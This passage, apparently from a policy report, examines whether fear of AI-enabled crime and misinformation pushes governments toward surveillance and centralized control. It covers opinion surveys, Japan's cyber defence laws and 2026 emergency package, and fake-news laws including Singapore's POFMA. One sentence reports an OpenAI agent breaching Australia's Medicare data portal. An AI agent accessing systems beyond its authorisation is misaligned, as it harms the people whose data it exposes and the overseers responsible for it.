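Threat increased support for war and for the president, while anxiety reduced it, but anxiety did not reduce support for surveillance. Huddy and colleagues suggest that anxious people feared war because it might provoke another attack, whereas most Americans expected surveillance to target other people. If so, people may be less tolerant of a rule requiring AI companies to record what every user types, because it would be harder to imagine it applying only to others.

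Psychologists disagree about which emotion matters most. *Anxiety in democratic life* reports that anxiety increases support for protective and potentially anti-democratic policies, in areas from public health to terrorism. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) attributes shifts in attitudes after terrorism mainly to anger, based on three experiments with 2,395 people, and finds that a fairly narrow set of attitudes shifts. If anger matters most, that is another reason to expect more demand for tough measures after AI-enabled crime, which has a culprit, than after job losses.

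These reactions had limits. *The clash between security and liberty in the US response to terror* concludes from opinion data that the public was not readily willing to give up liberties for security. Even in the months after the attacks, fewer than a third of Huddy's respondents wanted the government to monitor ordinary people's calls and emails. Public demand also cannot explain the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which began in secret during the same months.

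Perceived threat and anxiety fell during the autumn of 2001 and levelled off after the New Year. Support for the policies had not fallen by March 2002, when the survey ended. In Pew Research Center surveys, however, the share of Americans who thought it necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism fell from 55 percent shortly after the attacks to 40 percent in 2011. Public support could help the PATRIOT Act pass despite this later decline, because the act became law six weeks after the attacks.

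Surveys like these cannot fully separate the effects of fear from the effects of traits that make some people more fearful. Huddy and colleagues found that people with authoritarian attitudes, measured by how much they valued obedience in children, perceived more threat and wanted more surveillance. The researchers adjusted for these attitudes, but they had not interviewed the same people before the attacks.

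### What people would trade in the pandemic

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, with about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly survey in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. A longer survey of 13,352 people in seven countries added China and South Korea.

In the first weeks, 77 percent of respondents said they would sacrifice some of their own rights to protect public health. The figure was 83 percent in China, 61 percent in the United States and 42 percent in Japan. Chinese respondents may not have felt free to refuse, and the researchers left out some questions about democracy there because they were too sensitive.

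Worried people may differ from calm ones in other ways, so Alsan and colleagues looked for causes of fear outside respondents' control. They used sudden local rises in Covid-19 deaths, adjusting for the restrictions in force. They also randomly assigned half of the respondents to read how fast the virus could spread and see pictures of overwhelmed hospitals.

A one standard deviation increase in fear for health is roughly the difference between an average person and someone more worried than five-sixths of the population. When local deaths caused an increase of that size, the share of people willing to sacrifice their own rights rose by 10.5 percentage points. The share willing to relax privacy protections rose by 12.9 points, and the share willing to let the government control the media rose by 17.4. In the experiment, the same increase in fear raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights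 by 16 points.

The longer survey also asked people how many lives a measure would have to save before they would accept it. On average, respondents who had not seen the frightening material would let the government track infected people's phones if this saved at least 49 of every 100 people who would otherwise have died, and track everyone's phones if it saved at least 55. Greater fear lowered these thresholds to about 38 and 41. The gap between the thresholds for tracking infected people and tracking everyone is surprisingly small.

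Frightened respondents were also about 22 points more likely to want a link to a contact-tracing app. Asking for a link is better evidence than stating an opinion, though some people who ask never install the app.

People with less money and power were more likely to refuse. Respondents in the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing to sacrifice rights than those in the richest quarter, and those without a degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although the virus hit them harder. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also much less willing. Supporters of the governing party were slightly more willing, which fits Davis and Silver's finding about trust.

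Fear of losing money had a different effect from fear of illness. People who worried about their household finances were, if anything, slightly less willing to give up rights. This suggests AI-driven job losses might not produce the same reaction as a deadly threat. But the survey questions were about giving up rights to protect health, and people who fear for their jobs might answer differently if the government offered to protect those jobs.

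People's willingness to accept more government control fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between late March and mid-June 2020, as COVID-19 cases dropped and people worried less about their health. The link between fear and willingness stayed about as strong for the rest of the survey. People apparently become less willing to accept emergency controls as the danger fades, even if the law remains in force.

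People's willingness to accept more control also depends on what they know about the misuse of powers. For *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, the same researchers surveyed 8,206 people in five Western democracies and told some of them how China and South Korea had restricted civil liberties to contain the virus. Those people became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently, but no more supportive of democratic procedures in general.

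### Experiments with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the closest thing to an AI-enabled attack that experimenters have studied in any depth. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (2021), Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis fictional television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. The reports made people feel more threatened, which increased support for strict cybersecurity rules.

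People who saw a deadly attack tended to favour requiring the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw an attack without deaths were more supportive of oversight policies. A duty to warn places an obligation on the government, so support for it is not support for centralized control.

Political Violence at Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (2022) summarizes other experiments by members of the group. After seeing vivid news coverage of attacks on railways, participants demanded military strikes even when the authorities were unsure who was responsible. In another experiment, people who saw frightening cyberattacks by terrorists agreed to give up a wide range of civil liberties.

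A more realistic experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, Snider, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put 163 Jewish Israelis in a virtual railway station. Most watched a train derail and explode, then heard a news report that seven people had died. One version of the report blamed hackers and the other blamed a bomb. A control group saw the train arrive safely.

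Neither simulated attack significantly changed support for surveillance. On a six-point scale, support was only 0.02 points lower among people who experienced the cyberattack than in the control group. However, with around fifty people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. Jewish Israelis also live with a constant risk of terrorism, so they may not learn anything new from a simulated attack.

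People who saw greater threats to the country did want more surveillance, by about 0.4 points for each extra point of perceived threat. But the simulation barely changed how threatened people felt, so this link probably reflects opinions they already had. The measure of support also averaged a question about security cameras with one about monitoring private conversations, although accepting one is very different from accepting the other.

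Researchers choose at random who sees an invented attack, so these experiments can show that seeing it changed people's answers. They cannot show that the change lasted, since participants usually answer within minutes. An invented attack may affect answers less than a real one would, because nobody has died, or more, because participants hear no opposition politician arguing against the new powers and no expert explaining that the damage was limited.

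### What people want done about AI

Surveys find that many people worry about AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), almost 40 percent of American respondents were "extremely concerned" that fake photos and audio could be used to manipulate an election. Just over half were very or extremely concerned about AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving away personal information.

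There is much less evidence on whether such fears make people want more state control. Experiments on deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) have mostly tested whether people believe the fakes and whether seeing them reduces trust in the news. In 2020, for example, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a fake video of Barack Obama was more likely to leave British viewers uncertain than to fool them, and that this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

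The evidence is better on jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who had not read any political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic statement about AI and automation increased demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and reading an optimistic one reduced it by 2.6.

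The survey's policy options included taxes on robots, stricter regulation or the break-up of big technology companies, redistribution, education and tax credits. Some would give the government more control over companies, but legislatures could pass all of them without weakening any check on the executive. The options did not include surveillance or emergency powers, so the survey could not have measured demand for either.

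Battiston and colleagues also compared what people said with what they did by offering respondents a choice of three real petitions about AI. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Having to visit another website probably put some people off, but the gap is still a good reason to be careful with surveys in which most people say they would support a drastic measure. Just over half of those who signed chose a petition that supported both promoting the technology and protecting workers.

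These answers are two years old, and opinion may have hardened since. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, also found strong support for regulating AI, with no notable differences between occupations. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference, so the demand for regulation does not seem to come mainly from people who distrust the industry.

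### When fear turns against the government

After a conventional attack, the public often rallies behind its leaders, but cyberattacks may have the opposite effect. In September 2020, hackers disabled computers at a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a patient died after doctors had to send her to another city. Within weeks, researchers surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state and compared those who knew about the attack with similar people who did not.

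People who knew about the hospital cyberattack were less confident that the government could prevent future ones, by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. They were also angrier, which was associated with more confidence, and felt more dread, which was associated with less. The study emphasizes dread, but by its own estimates these two effects almost cancelled out, so most of the drop must have another explanation. Perhaps people concluded that the government had failed to protect a hospital.

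If AI-enabled attacks reduce trust in this way, Davis and Silver's results suggest that the public would be less willing to give the government new powers. Leaders would then find it harder to gain new powers openly, but they could still use the ones they already had.

Fear for jobs seems to damage trust in democracy. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes experiments that Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs ran in Britain and the United States. Participants who read about a future in which AI replaced human labour expressed less trust in democratic institutions than those who read about one in which it created new jobs. They were also less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. The researchers found a similar pattern in survey data from 38 European countries.

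People who trust their government less may oppose giving it new powers, but if they are also less involved in politics, the government could more easily take those powers anyway. For example, people who have stopped paying attention are unlikely to notice when a legislature renews a temporary law.

People may also object to AI as a tool of government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), hearing about the benefits of AI in routine government work made people trust the government somewhat more but feel less in control. When participants were told about a government that had come to depend on AI, 81.6 percent felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4 percent when humans did the work. Using AI to watch for AI-enabled crime might therefore frighten some of the people the government was trying to reassure.

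The clearest sign that some people want drastic change comes from *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political system as "rigged", especially if they valued their work for more than the pay. Those who worked mainly for the money were the most supportive of dismantling existing political institutions. This preference does not show whether they want more centralized control, because some people who want to dismantle institutions want a weaker central government, while others want a leader whom no court or parliament can stop.

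## How governments have responded to AI-enabled crime

Japan comes closest to a direct test of whether AI-enabled crime pushes a government toward centralized control. In 2026, hackers stole data from dozens of Japanese companies and agencies. The country's leaders linked the attacks to AI, and a senior politician spoke of an emergency. The cabinet adopted an emergency package within a month, but parliament had granted most of the powers involved long before the attacks.

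### A law that came before the attacks

On May 16, 2025, Japan's parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defence". *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* explains that the government had only reacted to attacks before, whereas the new laws are meant to prevent them. One law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as railways and power companies, to report attacks, and lets the government search communications data for signs of them. The other lets the police and the armed forces break into computers that attackers are using and disable them, a power that Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* also describes. The police normally need approval from an independent oversight commission, but in urgent cases they can notify it afterwards.

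The laws take effect in stages. According to Recorded Future, the commission dates from April 1, 2026, and the duty to report and the power to disable attackers' computers both began on October 1. The communications powers must begin by November 23, 2027. Companies therefore have to report attacks to the government for about thirteen months before it has the planned means to detect them itself.

Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, so the Diet limited the communications powers to traffic that crosses the border. The online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」 古川サイバー担当相*, sets out how they will work:

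1. The government obtains data by signing an agreement with an infrastructure operator or by copying traffic from equipment that connects Japan with other countries. For an agreement it only has to notify the commission. For copying it needs the commission's approval in advance.
2. Software picks out suspicious traffic without anyone reading it. The traffic must meet at least two conditions, such as an internet address or a command that investigators have linked to an attack.
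3. The government immediately deletes the rest.
4. It replaces details that identify people, such as email addresses, with codes.

The government may not keep traffic between two points inside Japan, however it obtained the data. As written, the law allows far narrower collection than the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* still raises serious questions about oversight and civil liberties. The commission will have no communications data to supervise until the powers take effect.

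Japan planned its active cyberdefense program before the breaches of autumn 2026. The program started on October 1, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). ABC News later wrote that the practice "was legalized in October", but the Diet had passed the law more than sixteen months earlier, and the start date had been known for months. On July 31, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to speed up preparations for the start, according to *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部* (prime minister's office, 2026). At the same meeting, ministers heard about Project YATA-Shield, a plan the government had drawn up in May in response to advances in AI.

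Japan was also carrying out a wider reform of its intelligence services. RUSI's *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability* describes a law to create a National Intelligence Council as part of the first of three stages. The Strategist's *Australia should welcome Japan's intelligence restructure* traces the reform to the coalition agreement of October 2025 and adds that Takaichi's election victory in February 2026 gave it a mandate. The autumn's attacks cannot have caused this reform. Because the government already wanted stronger security powers before the attacks, it is hard to say how much of what followed was due to them.

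### The breaches and the word "emergency"

The Japanese IT company Macnica counted 119 cyberattacks between January and October 6, 2026, compared with 86 in all of 2025 (Martins 2026, *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan*). About 68 percent of the 2026 attacks had occurred since July, at a rate of roughly 25 a month, up from about 6 a month in the first half of the year. Nearly all of the rise came before October 1, so the new reporting duty does not explain it.

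In Japan, the rail operator JR East lost 1.67 million email addresses, and the car rental company Times Car lost scans of customers' driving licences. The country's financial regulator warned banks not to accept licences from people opening accounts. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

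Those 830 reports probably came from far fewer attacks. Martins notes that a ransomware attack on one cloud company, IDC Frontier, reportedly led to leaks at hundreds of businesses, and each may have filed its own report. AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches, but neither count separates those from ordinary hacking. Japan therefore shows how a government responds when it believes AI is behind a crime wave, though that belief may not match AI's actual role.

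On October 9 Masaaki Taira, a former minister who led the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, declared "a state of emergency in cyber space". Pritchard (2026), in *Japan has declared a national cyber emergency*, mistakenly attributed the declaration to Japan's government and called the headquarters a cyber agency, which its name suggests. The declaration gave no official any new power. Japan's constitution does not give the cabinet general emergency powers, though separate laws cover emergencies such as disasters and epidemics. A researcher counting states of emergency from press reports could easily include this one by mistake.

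The statement may still have had political effects. Taira's group sent the government proposals dated October 20, and on October 26 Takaichi ordered ministers to produce an "emergency" package. In terms of securitization theory, a party official made the claim and the cabinet accepted it within three weeks. But the breaches might have persuaded the cabinet without Taira.

### The 10 billion yen package

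The cabinet adopted the package on November 6, eleven days after Takaichi ordered it. The software developer Jxck (2026), in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身*, a blog post that cites the finance ministry, breaks down the 10 billion yen (about $63 million):

- 4.1 billion yen for police equipment
- 3.8 billion for the security of systems run by the Digital Agency, which handles the government's online services
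- 2 billion for using AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems

About 40 percent of the money went to the police, and the rest went to protecting the government's own computers. The cabinet took all of it from a reserve fund that it can spend before asking the Diet for approval. Jxck points out that governments did the same for typhoons and Covid-19, and expects the spending to grow in later years because few people object to national security.

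The package created several teams besides the rescue team for companies under attack. According to ABC News, they include a "top gun" team of experts who will use AI to find weaknesses and counter hackers, and a support team from the defence ministry, the police and the National Cybersecurity Office to handle attacks that might threaten national security.

Jiji Press's *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026) reports that, in the same document, the government acknowledged that basic security had been inadequate in many of the breaches. One of its remedies was for organizations to delete personal data they no longer need. Hackers can't steal licence scans that a car rental company has deleted, and deleting them gives the government no new information about anyone.

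### From border traffic to domestic traffic

In a request that could matter much more, Prime Minister Takaichi also told Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, to consider revising the 2025 law so that the government could gather more information. According to *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which covers the November 6 meeting, Takaichi wanted infrastructure operators to report attacks within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. Takaichi also told Furukawa to study how the National Cybersecurity Office could analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already could for government bodies.

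Takaichi did not mention traffic that stays inside Japan, but the LDP's October proposals had asked the government to consider using domestic communications if foreign ones proved insufficient. By November 9, the government and the ruling parties were discussing this in earnest, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026).

Furukawa was more cautious the next day and said the government was only starting to consider how to approach the question. The minister said officials had not yet begun collecting traffic from abroad, so they did not know what problems would arise. Furukawa also suggested the alternative of bringing more companies into a council that shares information about attacks by consent. But on December 2, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Regierung will das Kommunikationsgeheimnis im Kampf gegen Cyberangriffe aufweichen*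 that the government was again examining access to domestic traffic without the consent of the people affected.

The 2025 law calls for a review about three years after the communications powers take effect, or around 2030. Takaichi asked for changes a year before the powers take effect. If the Diet agreed to domestic monitoring before that date, it would be expanding an untested power.

There is a reasonable case for domestic monitoring. A hacker abroad can take over a router in a Japanese home and use it to attack a Japanese company, so the last stage of the attack never crosses the border. But almost all the attack traffic reported by Recorded Future came from foreign addresses. That figure counts packets (small units of data), many of which are probably routine probes, so it doesn't rule out a few serious attacks from inside the country. The government's own admission about basic security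 is more telling, because if many of the companies had left obvious weaknesses open, they could have prevented those breaches without anyone monitoring domestic traffic.

*Japan's Cyber-Intelligence Overhaul is an Opportunity to Champion the Rule of Law* (Sugiyama, 2026), published by the legal website Just Security, presents the overhaul as a chance for Japan to demonstrate its commitment to the rule of law at home and abroad. Oversight would become harder if the law covered domestic traffic, because the commission would have to oversee a system that handled ordinary people's messages to each other. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that the government should soon publish its proposed rules for selecting, deleting and approving such data. In the debate over the wider intelligence reform, opposition parties have asked for stronger protection of the public's right to know what the government is doing.

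The package also speeds up discussions about forcibly blocking websites that display stolen personal data. *Japan to Set Up Expert Panel on Website Blocking* (2026) reported on November 11 that a panel would consider the issue. Blocking could protect the victims of a breach, but it requires internet providers to check which sites their customers are trying to visit, and someone has to keep the list of blocked sites. In 2018 a government panel failed to agree on a similar plan against pirated manga, partly because critics said it would violate the secrecy of communications.

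### Australia, South Korea, Britain and the United States

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Police surveillance would do little to prevent a case like this, because there was no hidden criminal to find. The obvious remedies are rules for AI companies, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, which would give the government more control over firms without letting it watch the public.

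South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said in early October that hackers appeared to have used AI against banks. Martins mentions nine hacked banks when describing Japan's troubles, but the Reuters story behind that figure is about South Korea. Lee's statement created no new government powers, though linking AI to the crime could help justify them later.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave companies advice. On November 24 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre judged that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but had not created new kinds of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly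 all of them.

That advice supports the view that existing institutions can absorb the shock. However, the British government may also see less need for new powers because it already has broad ones. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets its intelligence agencies intercept international communications in bulk, though a judge must approve each warrant. Japan is still building a comparable but smaller system. Counting only new powers would therefore make Japan's response look more drastic than Britain's, even if the British government can monitor more communications.

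In the United States, hackers were already among the official targets of section 702 surveillance. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning gave companies information but gave the FBI no new authority. The NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research went further, but the agency was responding to AI companies' discoveries rather than to a crime.

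Leiserson (2026) described three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees, and asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" before "the coming storm". Leiserson works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that develops security policy. The testimony called for the legislature to do more, which could mean more money or more federal authority but would not by itself free the president from any check.

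American policy might move some power from the government to companies. A French response to the Trump administration's new plan for cyber operations, listed on Just Security's *Digital Surveillance* page, objects to "hack-back", in which private companies break into the computers of whoever attacked them. France considers this unacceptable on its own territory, and Japan has reserved the job for its police and armed forces. If the United States let companies do it, the country would look more like the one Samuel Hammond describes in *AI and Leviathan*, where firms take over security from a slow state. But if officials chose the targets and directed the companies, hack-back would extend the government's reach.

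### Estonia's plan for living with attacks

Estonia has defended itself against a much larger adversary since the attacks of 2007. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a group of its officials, bankers, academics and technology executives argue that most countries now face more attacks than they can stop. They recommend making attacks "non-decisive", so that a break-in causes damage but no national crisis. Their doctrine has six parts:

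- Choose the few functions whose loss would endanger lives, the financial system or public order, and rehearse a fallback for each.
- Protect the services on which digital trust depends until breaking them costs more than an attacker can afford.
- Set minimum security standards, and let a regulator suspend services that are unsafe.
- Give defenders legal authority to act within hours.
- Train reservists, students and other citizens to help.
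- Tell the public the truth about attacks before anyone else does.

The last recommendation rests on Raieste and colleagues' argument that a sustained campaign against a democracy is meant mainly to make the country look broken to its own citizens. If so, hiding an attack would help the attacker, because people would eventually learn both that the system had failed and that the government had lied. The lower confidence among people who knew of the Düsseldorf hospital attack gives this argument some support, but that survey did not test whether openness would have helped.

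The recommendation about legal authority is the hardest to judge. Raieste and colleagues report that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days by 2023. Defenders who wait a week for permission may be too late. Under the doctrine, defenders would receive authority in advance and have their actions reviewed afterwards. This is a weaker check than prior approval, because a review cannot undo an intrusion into someone's privacy. Relying on later review is easier to accept for disconnecting an infected server than for reading messages.

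Granting the authority in advance also lets legislators debate it calmly. Japan's experience is consistent with this. The Diet wrote the 2025 law before the wave of breaches, limited it to border traffic, and included automatic deletion and an oversight commission. The proposal to include domestic traffic advanced faster after the breaches. One country's experience doesn't prove a general rule, but the contrast resembles that between FISA and the hurried PATRIOT Act.

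Estonia's plan involves some central control, since a regulator that can suspend a bank's online services has considerable power over the bank. But it places much of the work of defence outside the executive, with companies and trained citizens. It is a plan rather than an evaluation, and several of the people who wrote it help run the system they recommend. Two work for Nortal, a company whose business includes public-sector technology.

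### Capacity, duties and surveillance

The table sorts the main responses by whether they change capacity, duties on firms or surveillance. Three fit none of these categories, so the table lists the kind of power involved instead.

| Response | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: reports from critical infrastructure operators | Duty on firms | In force; passed before the attacks |
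| Japan: disabling attackers' computers | Police and military power | In force; passed before the attacks |
| Japan: analysing cross-border traffic | Surveillance power | Due by November 2027; passed before the attacks |
| Japan: 10 billion yen and expert teams | Added capacity | Adopted after the attacks |
| Japan: same-day reporting | Duty on firms | Goal set after the attacks |
| Japan: analysing domestic traffic, or suspicious traffic to private firms | Surveillance power | Under study |
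| Japan: blocking sites that show stolen data | Control over information | Under study |
| Australia: tighter AI rules | Probably duties on firms | Planned |
| Britain and the United States: warnings and advice | Added capacity | Issued |
| United States: private hack-back | Power for firms | Under debate |
| Estonia: the six-part doctrine | Mostly capacity and duties on firms | Recommended |

By early December, all the measures in the table that governments had adopted in response to the attacks added capacity. The surveillance powers either predated the attacks or were still being studied. So far, this fits the view that institutions absorb disruption better than it fits the view that disruption centralizes power.

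The timing makes this weak evidence, however. A cabinet can spend money from a reserve fund in days, while a new surveillance law usually takes months, so capacity would come first under either view. The United States passed such a law faster after September 11, but those attacks killed almost 3,000 people, while Japan's breaches mostly exposed personal data. The Japanese case is therefore a poor guide to how a government would respond if an AI-enabled attack killed many people.

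Looking at more countries would help if they were chosen without regard to the outcome. *Comparing National Trends in Cyber and Surveillance Expansion* (Novo, 2026) introduces a series on the growth of cyber and surveillance powers that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, convened with Just Security. The series began on October 19, before Japan adopted its package, which is further evidence that such powers were already growing for other reasons. But a series about expansion will naturally concentrate on places where powers expanded, so it is better suited to showing how governments gain these powers than how often they forgo them.

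Nobody can yet tell whether governments will keep these measures after the attacks end, because the attacks are only months old and had not clearly stopped by December. In Japan, the first signs will be whether the government submits a bill on domestic traffic to the Diet in 2027, and whether police funding stays higher if the number of breaches falls. The cross-border powers will take longer to assess, because they start by November 2027 and the review set by law is not due until about three years after that.

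## How governments have responded to false and AI-generated information

Governments began passing laws against false information long before AI could fake a politician's voice. By the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, more than half of the world's countries had at least one law on false or harmful online information. Many governments have responded to false information by regulating what people may say, whereas governments have mostly responded to AI-enabled crime with money and staff.

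### Counting "fake news" laws

*Chilling Legislation* (Lim and Bradshaw, 2023) counts 105 laws against false or misleading information adopted by 78 countries between 2011 and 2022. Only 14 date from before 2016. Governments adopted 36 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then 8 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Sixty-four of the countries provided for fines, 64 for prison, 31 for removing or correcting content, and 21 for administrative duties. Some of these duties also make surveillance easier. Vietnam, for example, makes technology firms store data inside the country, where police can more easily find out who runs a page.

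Many of these laws are vague about what they forbid. CNTI (2024), a research centre on news and technology, examined 32 "fake news" laws and bills from 2020–2023 and found that only seven defined "fake news". Fourteen let the government decide what was false, according to Nieman Lab, and the longest prison sentence was 20 years, in Zimbabwe.

*Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) covers all 193 UN members and counts 45 laws in 37 countries in 2016 and 151 laws in 102 countries in 2023. These totals are higher than the narrower count partly because the search went back to 1995 and included laws on true information shared to hurt someone, such as intimate photographs. They also include the 1996 US law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, which is close to the opposite of censorship. *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025) updates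 the narrower count to 80 of 177 countries for 2010–2022.

Chesterman found that countries with more internet users had a slight tendency to adopt these laws later, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of online falsehoods had driven them. The early adopters were generally poorer and less free. Recently, the number of countries with such a law has grown fastest in the UN's group of Western countries, from 2 in 2016 to 14 in 2023.

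Bradshaw and colleagues use securitization theory to explain the spread of these laws. They reviewed 57 studies and found that the explanations scholars gave most often were revelations about harm on social media (26 studies) and governments' wish to control information (25). Governments also borrowed arguments from abroad. Singapore cited Russian interference in the 2016 US election, and Kyrgyzstan cited British, French and German measures. The review reports which explanations scholars have emphasized, but it does not compare the 80 countries that passed such laws with the 97 that did not. It also classes all these laws as extraordinary measures, although many legislatures passed theirs through ordinary procedures.

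The laws differ greatly by type of government. Electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair, had 90 penalties or duties of the four kinds, while liberal democracies had 10. Based on V-Dem's 2022 count of 56 electoral autocracies and 32 liberal democracies, that is about 1.6 per electoral autocracy and 0.3 per liberal democracy. Penalties in liberal democracies can still be severe. In 2019, Denmark made it a crime to spread disinformation that helps a foreign state influence public opinion, with a maximum sentence of 12 years.

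Using data from the Committee to Protect Journalists, Lim and Bradshaw found that governments held 22 journalists on false-news charges in 2011–2015 and 225 in 2016–2022. The totals seem to come from adding up annual censuses, so a reporter who spent three years in prison may count three times. The charges could also rest on older laws, as they often do in Iran, so the new laws did not necessarily cause the rise.

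Governments that want to jail a reporter can usually do so without a law against false information. CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* counted 330 journalists in prison on December 1, 2025, and 61 percent of them faced "anti-state" charges such as terrorism or taking foreign money. The count does not include reporters who drop a story for fear of prosecution.

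Few governments have repealed these laws. In Chesterman's data, the number of laws that mention public health rose from 11 in 2019 to 33 in 2020, and governments later repealed at least eight. If all eight were among the 22 new laws, governments kept about 64 percent of the new ones. Malaysia repealed its 2018 Anti-Fake News Act after the opposition won an election, but in 2021 another government used an emergency ordinance to bring back similar offences for several months.

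### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, known as POFMA, lets any minister order a correction. Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* and the courts' guide to appeals describe the steps:

1. A minister concludes that a false statement of fact has reached at least one internet user in Singapore and that a correction is in the public interest. The public interest includes preventing a loss of confidence in the government.
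2. The POFMA Office sends a direction. The recipient must post a notice that the statement is false, but can leave the original up.
3. A recipient who disagrees must first ask the minister to cancel the direction.
4. If the minister refuses, the recipient has 14 days to appeal to the High Court, which normally hears the case within about a week and a half.

The law works quickly and lets recipients challenge a direction in court, but only on narrow grounds. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the recipient must show why the direction should not stand. The minister can act if any reasonable reading of a post is false, and the judges do not decide whether a correction serves the public interest. The court also held that a correction direction does not restrict free speech, because the author can keep making the original claim.

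In that case the opposition Singapore Democratic Party won on one point, when the court set aside half of a direction about the claim that "Local PMET employment has gone down" (PMET stands for professionals, managers, executives and technicians), according to *Court of Appeal’s Judgment on POFMA* by the party's lawyers, Eugene Thuraisingam LLP. The government then issued a new direction about the same Facebook post, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Media Statement On Court of Appeal's Judgement*.

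The table gives official totals from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026).

| Order | What it requires | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The author posts a notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform shows the notice to users who saw the statement | 39 |
| General correction direction | Large platforms or news media show the notice to everyone | 5 |
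| Stop communication direction | The author stops publishing the statement | 0 |
| Disabling direction | A platform blocks the statement in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | A platform restricts fake accounts or bots | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers block a site or page | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform blocks a site or page that ministers have listed as a repeat offender | 3 |

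Singapore scores 20 on Chesterman's index of legal powers, the maximum and the same as China and Syria. The index adds up scores for whom a law covers and what officials may do to them, so it measures what the law allows, not how officials use it. Singapore's ministers have used their mildest power far more than any of their other powers.

Ministers have probably used the law more often since the pandemic than during it. The POFMA Office handled 38 cases from the start of 2020 to March 2023, 21 of them about Covid-19. It has handled 92 in total. The other 54 date from either the last months of 2019 or the period since April 2023, which is as long as the period covered by the 38 cases. It seems unlikely that enough of the 54 date from 2019 to change the conclusion.

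Ministers have also used correction directions repeatedly against the same critics. The Online Citizen, a news site that often criticizes the government, and its affiliated pages have received 25 directions in six years, about one in six of all those issued, according to MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry. In March 2026 ministers also made the site publish a correction in *The Straits Times*, the country's main newspaper. The ministry says the site has a history of publishing falsehoods, which would also explain the high count. To tell whether ministers are targeting a critic or responding to more falsehoods, an independent group would have to check the disputed statements and a sample of pro-government claims that drew no correction.

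Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) moves the country toward centralized control because it gives ministers a new power over speech and keeps the courts' review narrow. How far depends on how much a compulsory notice harms the publisher. A notice embarrasses a large newspaper, but a small site that receives several can be put on the government's list of repeat offenders and lose its income.

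### Hungary's pandemic clause

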